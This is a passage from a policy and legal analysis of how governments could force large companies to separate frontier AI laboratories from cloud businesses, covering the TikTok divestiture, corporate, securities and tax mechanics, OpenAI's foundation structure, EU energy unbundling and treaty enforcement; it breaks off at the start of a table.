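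### The delays and the sale

TikTok went offline for American users that weekend but soon came back, as Wiggin and Dana's *Supreme Court Update* (2025) described. Donald Trump, who had promised to save the app, took office on January 20, 2025, and told the Justice Department not to enforce the law for 75 days. The statute allowed one extension if the President certified progress towards a sale. Trump issued four more orders, and the last delayed enforcement until January 2026.

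In December 2025, TikTok signed an agreement to create an American joint venture, according to NewsRadio 910 WLTP's *TikTok Signs Deal To Launch New US Joint Venture* (2025). The venture took over the following month, about a year after the law's original deadline. The software company Oracle, the investment firm Silver Lake and the Abu Dhabi fund MGX each hold 15%. Affiliates of ByteDance's existing investors hold 30.1%, other new investors 5%, and ByteDance itself 19.9%. The law treats a company as controlled by a foreign adversary if owners from an adversary country hold at least 20%.

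The venture has a mostly American board and keeps American users' data in Oracle's cloud. This makes it harder for ByteDance to obtain the data, addressing the concern that persuaded the Supreme Court. But the recommendation algorithm the venture retrains came from ByteDance, and ByteDance's side kept advertising and online shopping. Part of the business therefore still depends on ByteDance, although ownership of the data and the right to appoint most directors have changed hands.

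Officials and critics disagreed about how far this had separated TikTok from ByteDance. MediaPost's *Federal Employees Can Download TikTok On Government Devices* (2026) reported that in July 2026 the Justice Department concluded that the app now "functions independently of ByteDance", so an older ban on government devices no longer applied. PYMNTS's *White House Undoes TikTok Ban on Government Devices, Citing New Ownership* (2026) reported that the White House lifted that ban in August. Techdirt's *Government Lawyers Say Trump Admin Can Use TikTok Again* (2026) mocked the government's reading of the word "owned" and noted that users had never had to switch to a different app.

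The President decided both when to enforce the law and whether the sale satisfied it. Under the 1935 Act, by contrast, a company's shareholders could object in court before a plan took effect. An AI statute could require a judge to approve any extension and the final separation, and let rival companies sue if the government did nothing. It would also need a realistic deadline. BT needed 19 months to turn Openreach, already a separate division, into a separate company.

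### Which AI companies to cover

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a Carnegie Endowment paper, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that rules for the most capable AI should apply to large developers, whichever models they build. Their sample definition covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion developing broadly capable AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. A separation law could use a similar definition, although they had rules such as disclosure and safety audits in mind and do not propose breakups.

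Another option is to cover companies that use more than a set amount of computing to train a model. A California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024 set the threshold at 10^26 operations and a cost of at least $100 million. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that OpenAI's o1-mini, released that September, outperformed many leading models at mathematics and coding but almost certainly fell below the computing threshold. It is also unclear whether to count failed training runs, or the computing that one model uses to produce training data for another. Spending is easier for a regulator to check, although companies could try to label research costs as something else.

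A separation law needs a steadier threshold than a disclosure rule. A company that crosses the threshold for only one year can publish an extra report, but it cannot sell a laboratory and then buy it back a year later. The law could use average spending over three years rather than a single year's spending.

A statute could separate clouds from laboratories by barring a company that spends over $1 billion a year on frontier AI from sharing an owner with a company that earns over $5 billion a year from renting out computing power. Company A would have to choose between the two businesses. Company B could continue as it is, whereas a test based only on AI spending would cover it even though it has no cloud business to give up.

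Developers might spread their spending among several subsidiaries to stay below the limit. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that banking, labour and bankruptcy law already have ways to treat related companies as one, and that such evasion would be obvious in an industry with so few large developers. A separation law would have to distinguish a company that evades it by moving its laboratory into a subsidiary from one that complies by giving that subsidiary to independent owners.

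Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that a high spending threshold would miss smaller developers if dangerous abilities became cheap to develop. That gap matters less if the aim is to limit the power of the largest companies than if it is to prevent someone from building a biological weapon.

### Which businesses to separate

The 1933 Act named the two businesses that had to be separated, so banks knew at once what to do. The 1935 Act gave the SEC a standard to apply. This suited utility groups, which all served different areas, but applying the standard took many years. AI companies also differ from one another, and the boundary between a model and an application may move before an agency has finished dividing the first company.

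Congress could combine the two approaches by requiring in the statute that cloud businesses be separated from AI laboratories, and letting an agency grant limited exceptions. For example, a laboratory might be allowed to keep data centres for its own training and rent out up to 10% of their capacity. The statute would have to state plainly which decisions it leaves to the agency, because in 2024 the Supreme Court told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of unclear laws.

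### Contracts that replace ownership

The 1935 Act presumed control at 10% of voting shares, a test that a modern company could easily design its investments to avoid. Amazon's and Google's non-voting stakes in Anthropic would not have triggered that presumption, although the SEC could still have looked for a controlling influence. An AI statute could also count non-voting shares and treat convertible notes, such as Amazon's, as already converted.

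Control through contracts is harder to define. A parent could sell its laboratory but keep exclusive rights to the laboratory's models, a share of its revenue or a veto over its choice of supplier. It could also hire the researchers and license the models, as Microsoft did with Inflection. A statute could list these arrangements and presume control from any of them unless the company proved otherwise.

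A ban on every "operational relationship", as in the TikTok law, would go too far for a laboratory that still relies on its former parent's computers, because the laboratory might have to stop work on the day it became independent. A better rule would allow a supply contract for perhaps three years and require approval for any renewal.

### Laws that punish named companies

The US Constitution forbids bills of attainder, laws that punish particular people without a trial. Lower courts have allowed companies to rely on this ban. To decide whether a law punishes, judges look at whether it resembles historical punishments, whether it serves a purpose other than punishment, and what legislators said they wanted.

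Naming a company in a statute is therefore risky but sometimes lawful. The federal appeals court in Washington rejected all of TikTok's constitutional objections, including this one, according to the Congressional Research Service's *TikTok Inc. v. Garland*; the Supreme Court considered only the free speech objection. In 1998, another appeals court upheld parts of the Telecommunications Act that restricted the local telephone companies created by the AT&T breakup, although Congress had listed them by name. In both cases, the judges viewed the law as restricting business for a purpose other than punishment.

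After an accident at one of Consolidated Edison's nuclear plants, New York forbade the electricity company to pass the costs of the shutdown on to customers. The company won its case in 2002. The court relied partly on what legislators had said about the company in concluding that the state was punishing it.

Anthropic could make a similar argument if Congress passed a law to break up Anthropic alone after the company refused to drop its restrictions on military use. A law that covered every company above a spending limit would be safer, because the companies it covered could change and any of them could escape it by selling a business. The 1933 Banking Act's rule against sharing directors between banks and securities firms is a useful model. When the Supreme Court struck down a law in 1965 that barred Communist Party members from running trade unions, it contrasted that law with the banking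 rule, which applied to anyone with the same conflict of interest without condemning anyone.

A threshold written so that only one company could ever meet it would give Congress much less protection.

### Free speech

AI laboratories could argue that their models' answers are speech and that breaking up a laboratory interferes with it. A separation law would burden speech less than the TikTok law did, because the models could keep running under new owners. In 1978 the Supreme Court upheld a rule against owning a newspaper and a broadcasting station in the same town, including orders to sell in 16 cases. But the ruling rested partly on the shortage of broadcasting frequencies.

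American laboratories would have another advantage over ByteDance, because the justices gave great weight to China's control of TikTok and warned that a law aimed at any other speaker would need a separate analysis. The justices also deferred to Congress's predictions about national security. A court might do the same for a law meant to prevent the theft of model weights, but less readily for one meant mainly to lower the price of computing power.

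The reasons legislators give would matter a great deal. Preventing accidents and protecting competition are aims unrelated to what a chatbot says about politics. But if the law's sponsors complained that a model was too left-wing or too critical of the government, the laboratory would have good grounds to demand strict scrutiny. Even citing a fear that AI might manipulate voters could make the law harder to defend. Justice Neil Gorsuch, who agreed with the TikTok result, wrote that one man's "covert content manipulation" is another's "editorial discretion".

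## Corporate, securities and tax steps in a forced separation

After a government orders a company to separate its laboratory, the company still has to move the laboratory's staff, contracts and shares into a new company. Suppose a federal statute gives Company A 24 months to spin off its laboratory, and Company A, like most large American companies, is incorporated in Delaware. It could run into most of the obstacles below before the laboratory becomes independent. The last obstacle arises only if a nonprofit controls Company A.

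| Obstacle | What a statute can do | What a regulator can do | What takes time or money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directors' duties | Make the spin-off compulsory | Little | Appeals |
| Votes held by shareholders, founders or trusts | Override them | Nothing | Persuading or paying the holders |
| Lenders' consent | Override it, perhaps at the price of compensation | Little | Repaying loans or buying consent |
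| Insolvency | Protect the transfer from later lawsuits | Insist on more cash | Raising the cash |
| Contracts and licences | Transfer those under US law | Approve transfers of government contracts | Renegotiating the rest |
| Registration and audited accounts | Reduce the requirements | Grant exemptions | Preparing the accounts |
| Investment company rules | Exempt the parent | Exempt the parent | Selling the stakes |
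| Tax | Change the tax law | Confirm how the law applies | Paying the tax |
| A controlling nonprofit | Probably override state charity law | Decline to object | Negotiating terms |

### What the board still decides

Delaware directors normally decide whether a spin-off would benefit the company and its shareholders. A valid separation order takes that decision away. If the penalty for ignoring the order were $5 billion a year and the laboratory earned $10 billion, the directors still could not choose to ignore the order and pay the penalty, because Delaware courts regard knowingly breaking the law as disloyal even when it is profitable. The directors could appeal and ask a court to suspend the order in the meantime. Congress could shorten this stage by sending every challenge to a single court, as it did in the TikTok law.

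The board would also keep control over most of the terms, such as how much debt the laboratory takes on and what it pays for computing. Company A owns the whole laboratory until the separation takes effect, so the laboratory's directors are supposed to serve Company A's interests too. In 1986 the gas company Panhandle Eastern changed its contracts with a subsidiary, Anadarko, shortly before spinning it off. Anadarko sued, but the Delaware Supreme Court held in 1988 that Panhandle had owed no duty to Anadarko's future shareholders.

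Company A could therefore probably tie the laboratory to an expensive ten-year computing contract without breaking Delaware law. To prevent this, Congress could appoint an independent negotiator for the laboratory or require a regulator to approve the main contracts.

### Who could vote it down

Company A would first move the laboratory's assets into a new subsidiary. Under the Delaware Code's *Subchapter X. Sale of Assets, Dissolution and Winding Up*, shareholders have no vote on a transfer to a wholly owned subsidiary unless the company's charter gives them one. The board could then distribute the subsidiary's shares as a dividend, because the Delaware Code's *§ 173. Declaration and payment of dividends* (2023) allows dividends in property as well as cash. An ordinary spin-off therefore needs no shareholder vote.

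A sale to an outside buyer may need a shareholder vote, because holders of a majority of the voting shares have to approve a sale of "all or substantially all" of a company's assets. Courts ask whether the assets are vital to the company and whether selling them would substantially affect its existence and purpose, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker. The laboratory makes up only a fifth of Company A's value, so selling it would probably not require a vote. In 2004 a Delaware judge let Hollinger International sell its Telegraph newspapers, roughly half of its value, without one. It is less clear whether Company B would need a vote if it had to sell its whole product business.

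A company must hold any required shareholder vote even in an emergency. Stream TV, a failing technology company, agreed to transfer its assets to its secured creditors, the lenders with a claim on those assets. Its charter required a majority vote of Class B shareholders for any such transfer, according to an opinion from the Delaware Courts. The Delaware Supreme Court ruled in 2022 that insolvency did not remove the need for shareholder approval, as Stradley Ronon's *Shareholder approval is required under Delaware law* explains. The state legislature relaxed the general rule for such transfers in 2023 but did not change special voting requirements in existing charters.

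Special voting rights are common at AI companies because Delaware law lets a company give each class of shares whatever voting powers its charter describes. Anthropic's founders, with 50.1% of the general vote, could block any separation that required a general vote. A class of shareholders can usually also vote separately on a charter change that would harm its rights. Founders could use that right to keep their extra votes in both successor companies.

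Congress can override all these votes, because federal law prevails over state company law. One model is the Delaware Code's *§ 303. Proceeding under the Federal Bankruptcy Code of the United States* (2012), which lets a bankrupt company carry out a court's orders without any further action by its directors or shareholders. A separation statute would need equally broad wording. If it mentioned only "shareholder approval", a trust or investor with a contractual veto might argue that the veto survived.

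### Paying the debts of two companies

Loan agreements often forbid a borrower from giving away a major business, because the business's profits help repay the loan. Company A could repay such loans or offer the lenders a fee for their consent. Congress could also cancel the restrictions, since the constitutional ban on impairing contracts applies only to the states. The lenders might then demand compensation.

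Delaware law also limits dividends. Directors can pay them only from surplus (roughly, the value of the company's assets beyond its debts and stated capital) or, if there is none, from recent profits. The Delaware Code's *§ 174. Liability of directors for unlawful payment of dividend* (2021) makes directors personally liable for six years if they wilfully or negligently pay an unlawful dividend. No director could repay $400 billion, so Company A's board would want an outside expert to confirm that both companies were solvent.

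Creditors can challenge a spin-off years later if it left one of the companies unable to pay its debts. In 2006 the oil company Kerr-McGee completed the spin-off of its chemicals business, Tronox, which took on decades of environmental liabilities and went bankrupt in 2009. A court found that Kerr-McGee had unlawfully moved its valuable oil and gas assets out of creditors' reach, and Kerr-McGee's new owner agreed in 2014 to pay $5.15 billion.

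A laboratory with a high valuation can still run out of cash. If yearly revenue at Company A's laboratory fell from $50 billion to $35 billion while costs stayed at $40 billion, the laboratory would lose $5 billion a year. It could cover those losses for one year with $5 billion in cash, or for six years with $30 billion. Congress could protect the spin-off from creditors' lawsuits, but someone would still have to fund its losses.

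### Contracts, model weights and patents

Company A needs the other party's consent to transfer many of its contracts to the laboratory, and a chip supplier might demand a higher price for giving it. A newspaper that licensed its archive to Company A for training might object to a second company using it. US courts generally treat a patent licence as personal to the company that received it, so the laboratory might need new licences from outside patent owners.

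OpenAI's contracts with Microsoft would raise similar problems. Fortune reported that under their October 2025 terms, Microsoft kept its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until 2030 or until AGI is verified, whichever comes first. OpenAI also committed to buying another $250 billion of services from Azure, Microsoft's cloud business. If a law split OpenAI into a research company and a deployment company, the research company would hold the methods, while the deployment company might need most of the computing. Microsoft would want both companies to guarantee the full $250 billion, but each might be unable to pay that much alone.

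Congress could pass a separation statute that assigns listed contracts to the laboratory and cancels any clauses forbidding the transfer. Under the Delaware Code, a court-appointed receiver similarly gains title to a company's property without any deed. Foreign courts might not accept a statutory transfer of a contract with, for example, a Taiwanese chip maker. Company A might then have to keep the contract for a time and pass the chips on to the laboratory.

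Copying model weights is quick, but the two companies need a cut-off date that settles who owns a model still in training. Company A's advertising business may already depend on one of the laboratory's models. The business could buy access from the laboratory, or keep a copy under a licence that forbids further training. If it kept a copy, both companies would have to guard the weights, because a leak from one could end trade secret protection for both.

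Patents need a single owner because, under US law, each co-owner can normally license a patent to anyone without asking the others. If Company A and the laboratory owned the patents jointly, Company A could license them to the laboratory's rivals. It would be safer for the laboratory to own the patents and give Company A a licence for particular uses.

### Registering the new shares

A company that sells shares to the public normally has to register the sale with the SEC and publish a detailed description of its business. A spin-off can avoid this if it meets five conditions in the SEC's *Staff Legal Bulletin No. 4* (1997):

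- Shareholders pay nothing for the new shares.
- They receive the shares in proportion to their existing holdings.
- The parent gives them and the market adequate information.
- The parent has a valid business purpose.
- If the parent acquired the shares in a private sale, it has held them for at least two years.

SEC staff did not discuss spin-offs ordered by law, but their examples of a valid purpose include letting each business work with the other's competitors, which is one reason to separate a cloud business from a laboratory. The two-year rule does not apply to a subsidiary that the parent created, but it could delay a company such as Amazon or Google if a law required the company to distribute recently bought Anthropic shares to its shareholders.

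The condition on information would affect an unlisted laboratory most. Because Company A already reports to the SEC, the laboratory would have to register its shares under the Securities Exchange Act, which governs companies' regular disclosures. It would then publish annual and quarterly reports even if no exchange listed its shares. A law that kept the laboratory off the stock market would protect its managers from a daily share price but would still leave its accounts public.

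A laboratory of this size would normally need audited income statements for three years, even though it had never been a separate company. Accountants would have to reconstruct them by dividing Company A's shared costs, and the laboratory's reported profit would depend heavily on how they split the data centre bill. The SEC can accept fewer financial statements or grant an exemption, but investors would then know less about the shares they were receiving. The SEC's *Spin-Offs* explains that the agency checks disclosures but does not judge whether the shares are a good investment.

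Company A's board would set a record date, and shareholders on that date would receive one laboratory share for every ten Company A shares they owned. Someone with 25 Company A shares would be due two and a half laboratory shares. Companies usually hire an agent to combine the fractions, sell them and send shareholders the money. The SEC staff assumed an open market when it exempted these sales, so an unlisted laboratory would have to issue fractional shares or pay cash based on an estimate of their value.

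### Trading during secret talks

Company A might negotiate with the government for months before an order became public. US law usually lets a company keep even important negotiations private until a specific rule requires disclosure, for example within four business days of signing a major agreement outside its ordinary business. But it cannot deny that talks are taking place, and it should not buy back its own shares while it knows something important that the sellers do not.

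In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), a case about a company that had denied being in merger talks, the Supreme Court held that the importance of an uncertain event depends on its probability and size. Suppose investors would value Company A at $30 a share less if it had to separate, and the chance of a settlement requiring this is 40%. The expected loss is $12 a share, or $120 billion for the whole company. A reasonable investor would want to know about a possible loss of that size, even though the settlement will probably not happen.

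A manager who sold 1,000 shares at $200 before such an announcement would avoid a $30,000 loss. The sale would probably be a crime under insider-trading rules. These rules also cover outside lawyers who misuse a client's information, and a 2012 law confirmed that the rules apply to members of Congress and federal officials. Company A would keep a list of everyone who knew about the talks and bar them from trading. A large separation would involve hundreds of engineers, bankers and officials, so a leak would be likely. Short negotiations and an early announcement would reduce that risk more than any exemption from disclosure rules could.

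### Unlisted shares and minority stakes

Company B does not report publicly, so splitting it in two would not automatically require either successor to do so. SEC staff have let unlisted parents spin off unlisted subsidiaries when shareholders received a description of the business and could transfer their new shares only in limited situations. These transfer limits prevented a public market from developing before the subsidiary registered.

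A company can also become subject to public reporting by having too many shareholders. It generally has to register once it has more than $10 million in assets and a class of shares with either 2,000 registered holders or 500 who are not accredited investors, a category based mainly on wealth, income or professional knowledge. Employees who received their shares as pay under certain exemptions do not count. Company B could therefore stay below the limit with 1,200 investors and 6,000 staff shareholders. After a split, the staff would receive some of their shares as existing shareholders, not as pay, so the SEC would need to say whether they now counted, or Congress could settle this in the statute.

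After a separation, a parent that keeps stakes in its former businesses can count as an investment fund under the Investment Company Act of 1940 once such holdings exceed 40% of its assets, leaving out cash and government bonds. Suppose Company B put its research and products into two companies, each worth $250 billion, and kept 30% of each. The stakes would be worth $150 billion. If Company B's only other assets were data centres worth $50 billion, the stakes would make up 75% of its assets.

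Yahoo registered as an investment company in 2017, under the new name Altaba, after it sold its internet business to Verizon and kept its stakes in Alibaba and Yahoo Japan. The Investment Company Act would limit Company B's borrowing, its use of shares to pay staff and its dealings with the companies it partly owned. Majority stakes in operating businesses generally do not count towards the Act's 40% threshold, but a separation law would probably forbid them. Company B could use a one-year grace period to distribute its stakes, or ask the SEC for an exemption.

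### The tax bill

Selling a business outright is almost always taxable, as *Conglomerate Spin-Offs* notes, so American companies often prefer spin-offs. Under section 355 of the US tax code, neither the parent nor its shareholders pay tax when the separation takes place. Treasury's summary, reproduced in Tax Notes' *IRS Publishes Proposed Anti-Morris Trust Regs*, lists several of the conditions. The most important for Company A are:

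- It controls at least 80% of the laboratory beforehand and distributes at least that much.
- It and the laboratory have each run an active business for five years.
- The separation has a real business purpose other than saving federal tax.
- The original owners keep a substantial interest in both companies.
- The spin-off is not mainly a device for paying out profits without tax on dividends.

A government order helps meet the third condition. The Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 1.355–2 Limitations* (2004) gives the example of an oil company that buys a competitor and is ordered to give it up six years later after an antitrust case. Treasury accepts that the order gives the spin-off a business purpose. An order under a separation statute would probably count too, although the example does not cover it.

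If the spin-off failed one of the other conditions, the tax could be very large. Suppose Company A's tax records value the laboratory at $40 billion, mostly from past spending, and it is now worth $400 billion. Company A would owe 21% of the $360 billion gain, or $75.6 billion. A shareholder with 100 Company A shares would receive laboratory shares worth $4,000, which could count as a dividend. At a 20% rate, the shareholder would owe $800. If the laboratory shares were unlisted, the shareholder might be unable to sell some to pay the tax.

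Young AI businesses could fail the five-year condition, and so could a laboratory that the parent recently bought for cash. It is unclear whether a research company with no sales would qualify. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) traditionally expected an active business to collect income, but in 2019 it suspended two old rulings on this point while it studied research companies.

Company A would owe tax on its gain if others acquired half or more of the laboratory under the same plan as the spin-off. A law that required the spin-off and gave half the laboratory's shares to a government fund, like the one Sanders proposed, might trigger this rule. Congress would need to add an exception to avoid the tax.

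The IRS can tell a company in advance how it will treat a particular spin-off, but it cannot change the statutory conditions. In September 2025 it withdrew two sets of proposed spin-off regulations after mostly critical comments, according to The Tax Adviser's *IRS withdraws prop. regs. affecting corporate spinoff transactions* (2025). In January 2026 an IRS official said that no broad replacement was planned and invited companies to request individual rulings, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Further Broad Spinoff Rules Aren’t Planned, IRS Official Says* (2026).

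### Why du Pont's shareholders needed a special law

In *United States v. E.I. du Pont de Nemours & Co* (1961), the U.S. Supreme Court required du Pont to dispose of its 23% stake in General Motors, or 63 million shares, within ten years. The spin-off exemption did not apply because du Pont held far less than 80% of the carmaker. The trial judge had refused to order the divestiture largely because of the tax that du Pont's shareholders would owe. The Supreme Court ordered it even though it accepted that the tax and market effects would be harmful.

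The Senate Committee on Finance's *Distributions of Stock Pursuant to Orders Enforcing the Antitrust Laws* (1961) explains that Congress intervened because taxing the distribution would have hurt innocent shareholders of both du Pont and General Motors. Du Pont's shareholders would have owed income tax on the full value of the General Motors shares they received, and many would have had to sell shares to pay it. Those sales would have pushed down the share price for General Motors' other shareholders.

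The solution was to treat the distribution as a return of part of each shareholder's original investment. In the committee's example, someone had paid $100 for a du Pont share and received General Motors shares worth $60. The old rule would have taxed the whole $60 as income. Under the new one, the shareholder owed nothing immediately, but the recorded cost of the du Pont share fell to $40, so a later sale would produce a larger taxable gain. Someone who had paid $40 for the du Pont share would have to report a $20 gain immediately. The committee expected that generally only people who had bought before 1950 would owe tax.

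Congress was less generous to Christiana, an investment company that owned about a third of du Pont. Companies could deduct 85% of the dividends they received from other companies. Under the old rule, Christiana would have counted each General Motors share as a $2 dividend, based on what du Pont had paid for it, and owed 16 cents in tax. The new rule used the $45 market value, which raised the tax to $3.51 a share. Christiana expected to receive about 20 million shares, so the change would increase its tax by roughly $67 million.

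The relief became law in February 1962, less than nine months after the Supreme Court's decision, and du Pont distributed the last of the shares in 1965. But *Public Law 87-403* (U.S. Congress, 1962) covered only antitrust cases begun by January 1, 1959. It also required a deadline of three years or less and gave no relief if the company had broken the law intentionally.

Company A would probably not need a similar law, since it owns the whole laboratory. Amazon and Google might, because neither owns close to 80% of Anthropic. At the listing valuation of about $1.5 trillion, Amazon's 14.6% was worth roughly $219 billion. If a law made Amazon distribute those shares, its shareholders could face the same tax as du Pont's. Because Congress changed the rule in the 1980s, Amazon would also owe tax on its own gain, which du Pont did not. Copying the 1962 law would therefore address only the shareholders'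 tax.

### A laboratory controlled by a foundation

OpenAI would be harder to divide than Company A because the OpenAI Foundation, a charity, controls it for a public purpose. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, represents the beneficiaries of the state's charities, which in OpenAI's case means all of humanity. She began examining OpenAI's reorganisation in October 2024 and hired the investment bank Moelis to assess it. A year later she agreed not to object, on conditions listed in the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, obtained similar promises in a separate agreement.

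Together, the two sets of terms protect the Foundation's control in four ways:

- The Foundation's consent is necessary before OpenAI Group sells material assets, issues most kinds of new voting shares or changes its public purpose.
- On safety and security, the Group's directors can consider only the mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity, not shareholders' profits.
- A safety committee of the Foundation's board can stop the release of a model, even one that meets OpenAI's own risk limits.
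- The Foundation has to give California 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control or gives up its right to appoint the Group's directors.

The 21-day period gives the state advance warning of the plan but no power to veto it. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) lets the state hire experts at the Foundation's expense to examine the plan, and sends disputes to a San Francisco court. If the attorney general objected to the plan, he would probably have to sue.

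If Congress ordered OpenAI to split into a research company and a deployment company, the statute could probably override both the Foundation's veto and the states' conditions. But the safety committee's power covers only the Foundation and the companies it controls. If the Foundation kept control of only the research company, the committee could no longer stop the deployment company from releasing a model. To preserve the committee's power, the statute would have to give the Foundation the same special shares in both successors and copy the rule on safety decisions into both charters. The Foundation would then choose both boards, which might defeat the purpose of the split.

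The Foundation's financial stake also needs protection. It was worth about $130 billion at the time of the reorganisation, according to Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025). A proportional spin-off would give the Foundation the same percentage of both companies, but its warrant, which pays out if the share price rises more than tenfold, would need new terms. Suppose a $100 share became a research share worth $60 and a deployment share worth $40. If the research share then rose to $900 and the deployment share to $80, a warrant on their combined value would pay nothing, because the total of $980 is below $1,000. A separate warrant on the research company would pay, because its share rose fifteenfold. Whoever set the new terms would have to choose between these versions before knowing which company would do better.

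The first year of the new structure gives mixed evidence on how well the conditions work. Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, testified in a court case that it had formally asked for two model releases to be delayed and had met no resistance, according to the *Sept. 2026 Update* (2026) from Not For Private Gain, a group of critics who had opposed the original reorganisation plan. The group found no public evidence that the Foundation had dedicated staff overseeing the company. By then, OpenAI had also not named a second director to serve only on the Foundation's board, which it was supposed to do within a year. It was unclear whether the safety committee had played any part in the decisions that preceded the attack on Hugging Face.

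Weiss, in *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups*, doubts that formal control can do much by itself. Investors and cloud companies can pressure mission-minded directors by threatening to withhold money or computing power, and the directors may give in if they fear the company will otherwise fail. A split could increase this pressure on OpenAI's research company, which would depend on the deployment company for much of its revenue. If the deployment company threatened to buy its next model elsewhere, the research company's directors might approve a release they would otherwise have delayed.

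## Separation required by an international agreement

A government that separates its cloud companies from its AI laboratories may worry that foreign companies will remain integrated and gain an advantage. An international agreement could make several countries act together. But treaties bind states and rarely bind companies directly. Governments agree on a rule, each passes a national law, and a regulator or court applies that law to particular companies.

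Suppose twelve states agree that no company may both run a large cloud business and train frontier models. Company A, which does both, is incorporated in Delaware and has a research office in London and data centres in Ireland. A US statute could make the parent company give up its shares in every part of the AI laboratory, including the British subsidiary. Britain and Ireland might have to change their own laws on employment, contracts or data before the local staff and equipment could move. A country where Company A only has customers could not carry out the spin-off, but it could keep the company out of its market until the spin-off was complete, much as the US threatened to do with TikTok.

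The US has passed many laws to carry out treaties that restrict private companies. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) cites a 1998 law that applied the Chemical Weapons Convention to American companies, and changes to the Clean Air Act that followed the Montreal Protocol, the treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Both laws control what companies make and sell but don't change who owns them.

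### What a treaty cannot do in the United States

The president can ratify a treaty only if two thirds of the senators present agree. Congress can instead approve an international agreement by simple majority in both houses, as it usually does with trade deals. Either way, an agreement on separation would almost certainly need a statute to carry it out.

In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Supreme Court considered an International Court of Justice ruling that the US had to review the convictions of 51 Mexicans. The Supreme Court held that the US had a treaty duty to comply, but that Texas courts did not have to, because Congress had passed no law requiring it. It also held that the president could not order them to comply on his own authority.

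A treaty also cannot remove constitutional rights. In 1957 the Supreme Court refused to let military courts try the wives of American servicemen abroad, even though agreements with the host countries allowed it. An AI company could therefore challenge a treaty-based law, like any other law, for restricting speech, punishing without trial or taking property without compensation. If Congress later passed a law that contradicted the treaty, American courts would apply that law, although the US would still be breaking its promise to other countries.

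A separation statute would override state company law, so it would have to make that explicit. In 2014 the Supreme Court overturned the conviction of a Pennsylvania woman who had spread chemicals on a rival's doorknob. Prosecutors had charged her under the 1998 chemical weapons law, but the Court would not read that law as replacing ordinary state criminal law without a clear statement from Congress.

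An international AI agency could not, on its own, change the rules for American companies after the US had joined. Members of the Montreal Protocol agreed on limits to the use of methyl bromide, a pesticide, after the US had joined that treaty. A federal appeals court held in 2006 that these limits were not US law, because treating them as law could mean that Congress had handed its powers to an international body. If an AI agency lowered a spending threshold from $1 billion to $500 million, American companies could ignore the change until Congress or a US regulator adopted it.

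### How the European Union separated energy networks

The EU has already made its member states separate two kinds of business. Many European energy groups owned the high-voltage lines or gas pipelines that their competitors needed. In 2007 the European Commission proposed that these groups sell their networks or hand them to an independent operator. France, Germany and six other states objected and obtained a third option, so the directives of 2009 let each state choose among three models:

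| Model | Who owns the network | Who runs it | Main safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ownership separation | A company that no energy supplier controls | The same company | Nobody may control a supplier and also hold votes or appoint directors in the network company |
| Independent system operator | The energy group | An outside company | The group must pay for the investments the operator plans, or let others pay |
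| Independent transmission operator | A subsidiary of the energy group | The same subsidiary | Separate staff and equipment, a compliance officer and close regulation |

The second and third models were available only where an energy group already owned the network in September 2009, so nobody could use them to create a new combination.

Most states chose ownership separation for electricity. France kept its grid company, RTE, inside the energy group EDF as an independent transmission operator, a model Austria and Hungary also used. Very few states chose an independent system operator. In Germany the result differed by company. E.ON sold its grid to the Dutch company TenneT in 2010 because it had promised the Commission a sale to end an antitrust investigation, while EnBW kept its grid in a subsidiary.

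The rules for such subsidiaries are stricter than BT's arrangement with Openreach. Most of the senior managers must have spent three years away from the rest of the group before taking the job, and they must wait four years before going back. If the subsidiary fails to build a line in its ten-year plan, the regulator can invite other investors to build it or make the subsidiary accept outside capital. Under similar rules, a regulator could make Company A's cloud business accept outside capital for data centres that rival laboratories need. But, as at BT, the group would still have some reason to favour its own businesses.

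The directives let a state own both a network and a supplier if different public bodies control them. Sweden owns both its national grid and the power company Vattenfall. An AI agreement would need a rule on this too, because a public fund might hold shares in both cloud companies and laboratories. In a country where the state controls most large companies, moving a laboratory from one state body to another might change very little.

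Some EU states carried out the directives late or incompletely. They had until March 2011 to pass their laws, and the Commission took several late states, including Poland and the United Kingdom, to the EU's Court of Justice. In 2021, twelve years after the directives, the Court ruled that Germany's law was too narrow because it ignored the groups' activities outside the EU and applied the waiting periods for managers only to jobs in a group's energy businesses.

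The Netherlands went further than the EU required and banned energy groups from owning local distribution networks. The companies argued that the ban violated the free movement of capital. The Court of Justice held in 2013 that a state could justify such a ban, and the Dutch Supreme Court upheld the Dutch ban in 2015. Eneco and Delta, which had resisted, split in 2017.

### When one state does not act

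Few international agreements have a court as strong as the EU's. If one state fails to pass the law the agreement requires, the others can usually complain, restrict trade or stop meeting their own obligations.

The plan by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is designed to speed up enforcement. An accused state would have 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to explain itself. An executive council could demand more monitoring or the surrender of AI chips, call for sanctions, or recommend measures as severe as cyberattacks and military strikes. But the council would initially consist of the US and China and could act only if both agreed, so either could block a decision against itself. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a related draft that accompanies the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has a council of 15 states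 that decides most questions by majority. Its drafters warn that they are "not well-versed in international law".

If an international agreement failed, a separation would also be harder to reverse than a pause. If another country broke a joint limit on training, the US could let its companies resume training within days, but it could not easily reunite Company A with a laboratory that now had different shareholders and its own suppliers.

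Governments could reduce this risk by separating companies in stages. Company A might first move its laboratory into a subsidiary, then give the voting rights to an independent trustee. It would distribute the shares only after inspectors confirmed that foreign companies had reached the same stage. If another country withdrew before then, the trustee could return the voting rights, but the trusteeship would have to last until the slowest country caught up.

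### What three AI plans ask of companies

None of three detailed plans for AI development contains a procedure for dividing a laboratory, or for valuing it and paying its owners. Forethought's proposal, which includes a draft treaty, would have governments take over development through a joint AGI project. The MIRI plan would halt progress towards superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, would leave AGI to companies with shareholders around the world and have governments protect those investors.

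| Plan | What companies would have to accept | Restructuring | Payment |
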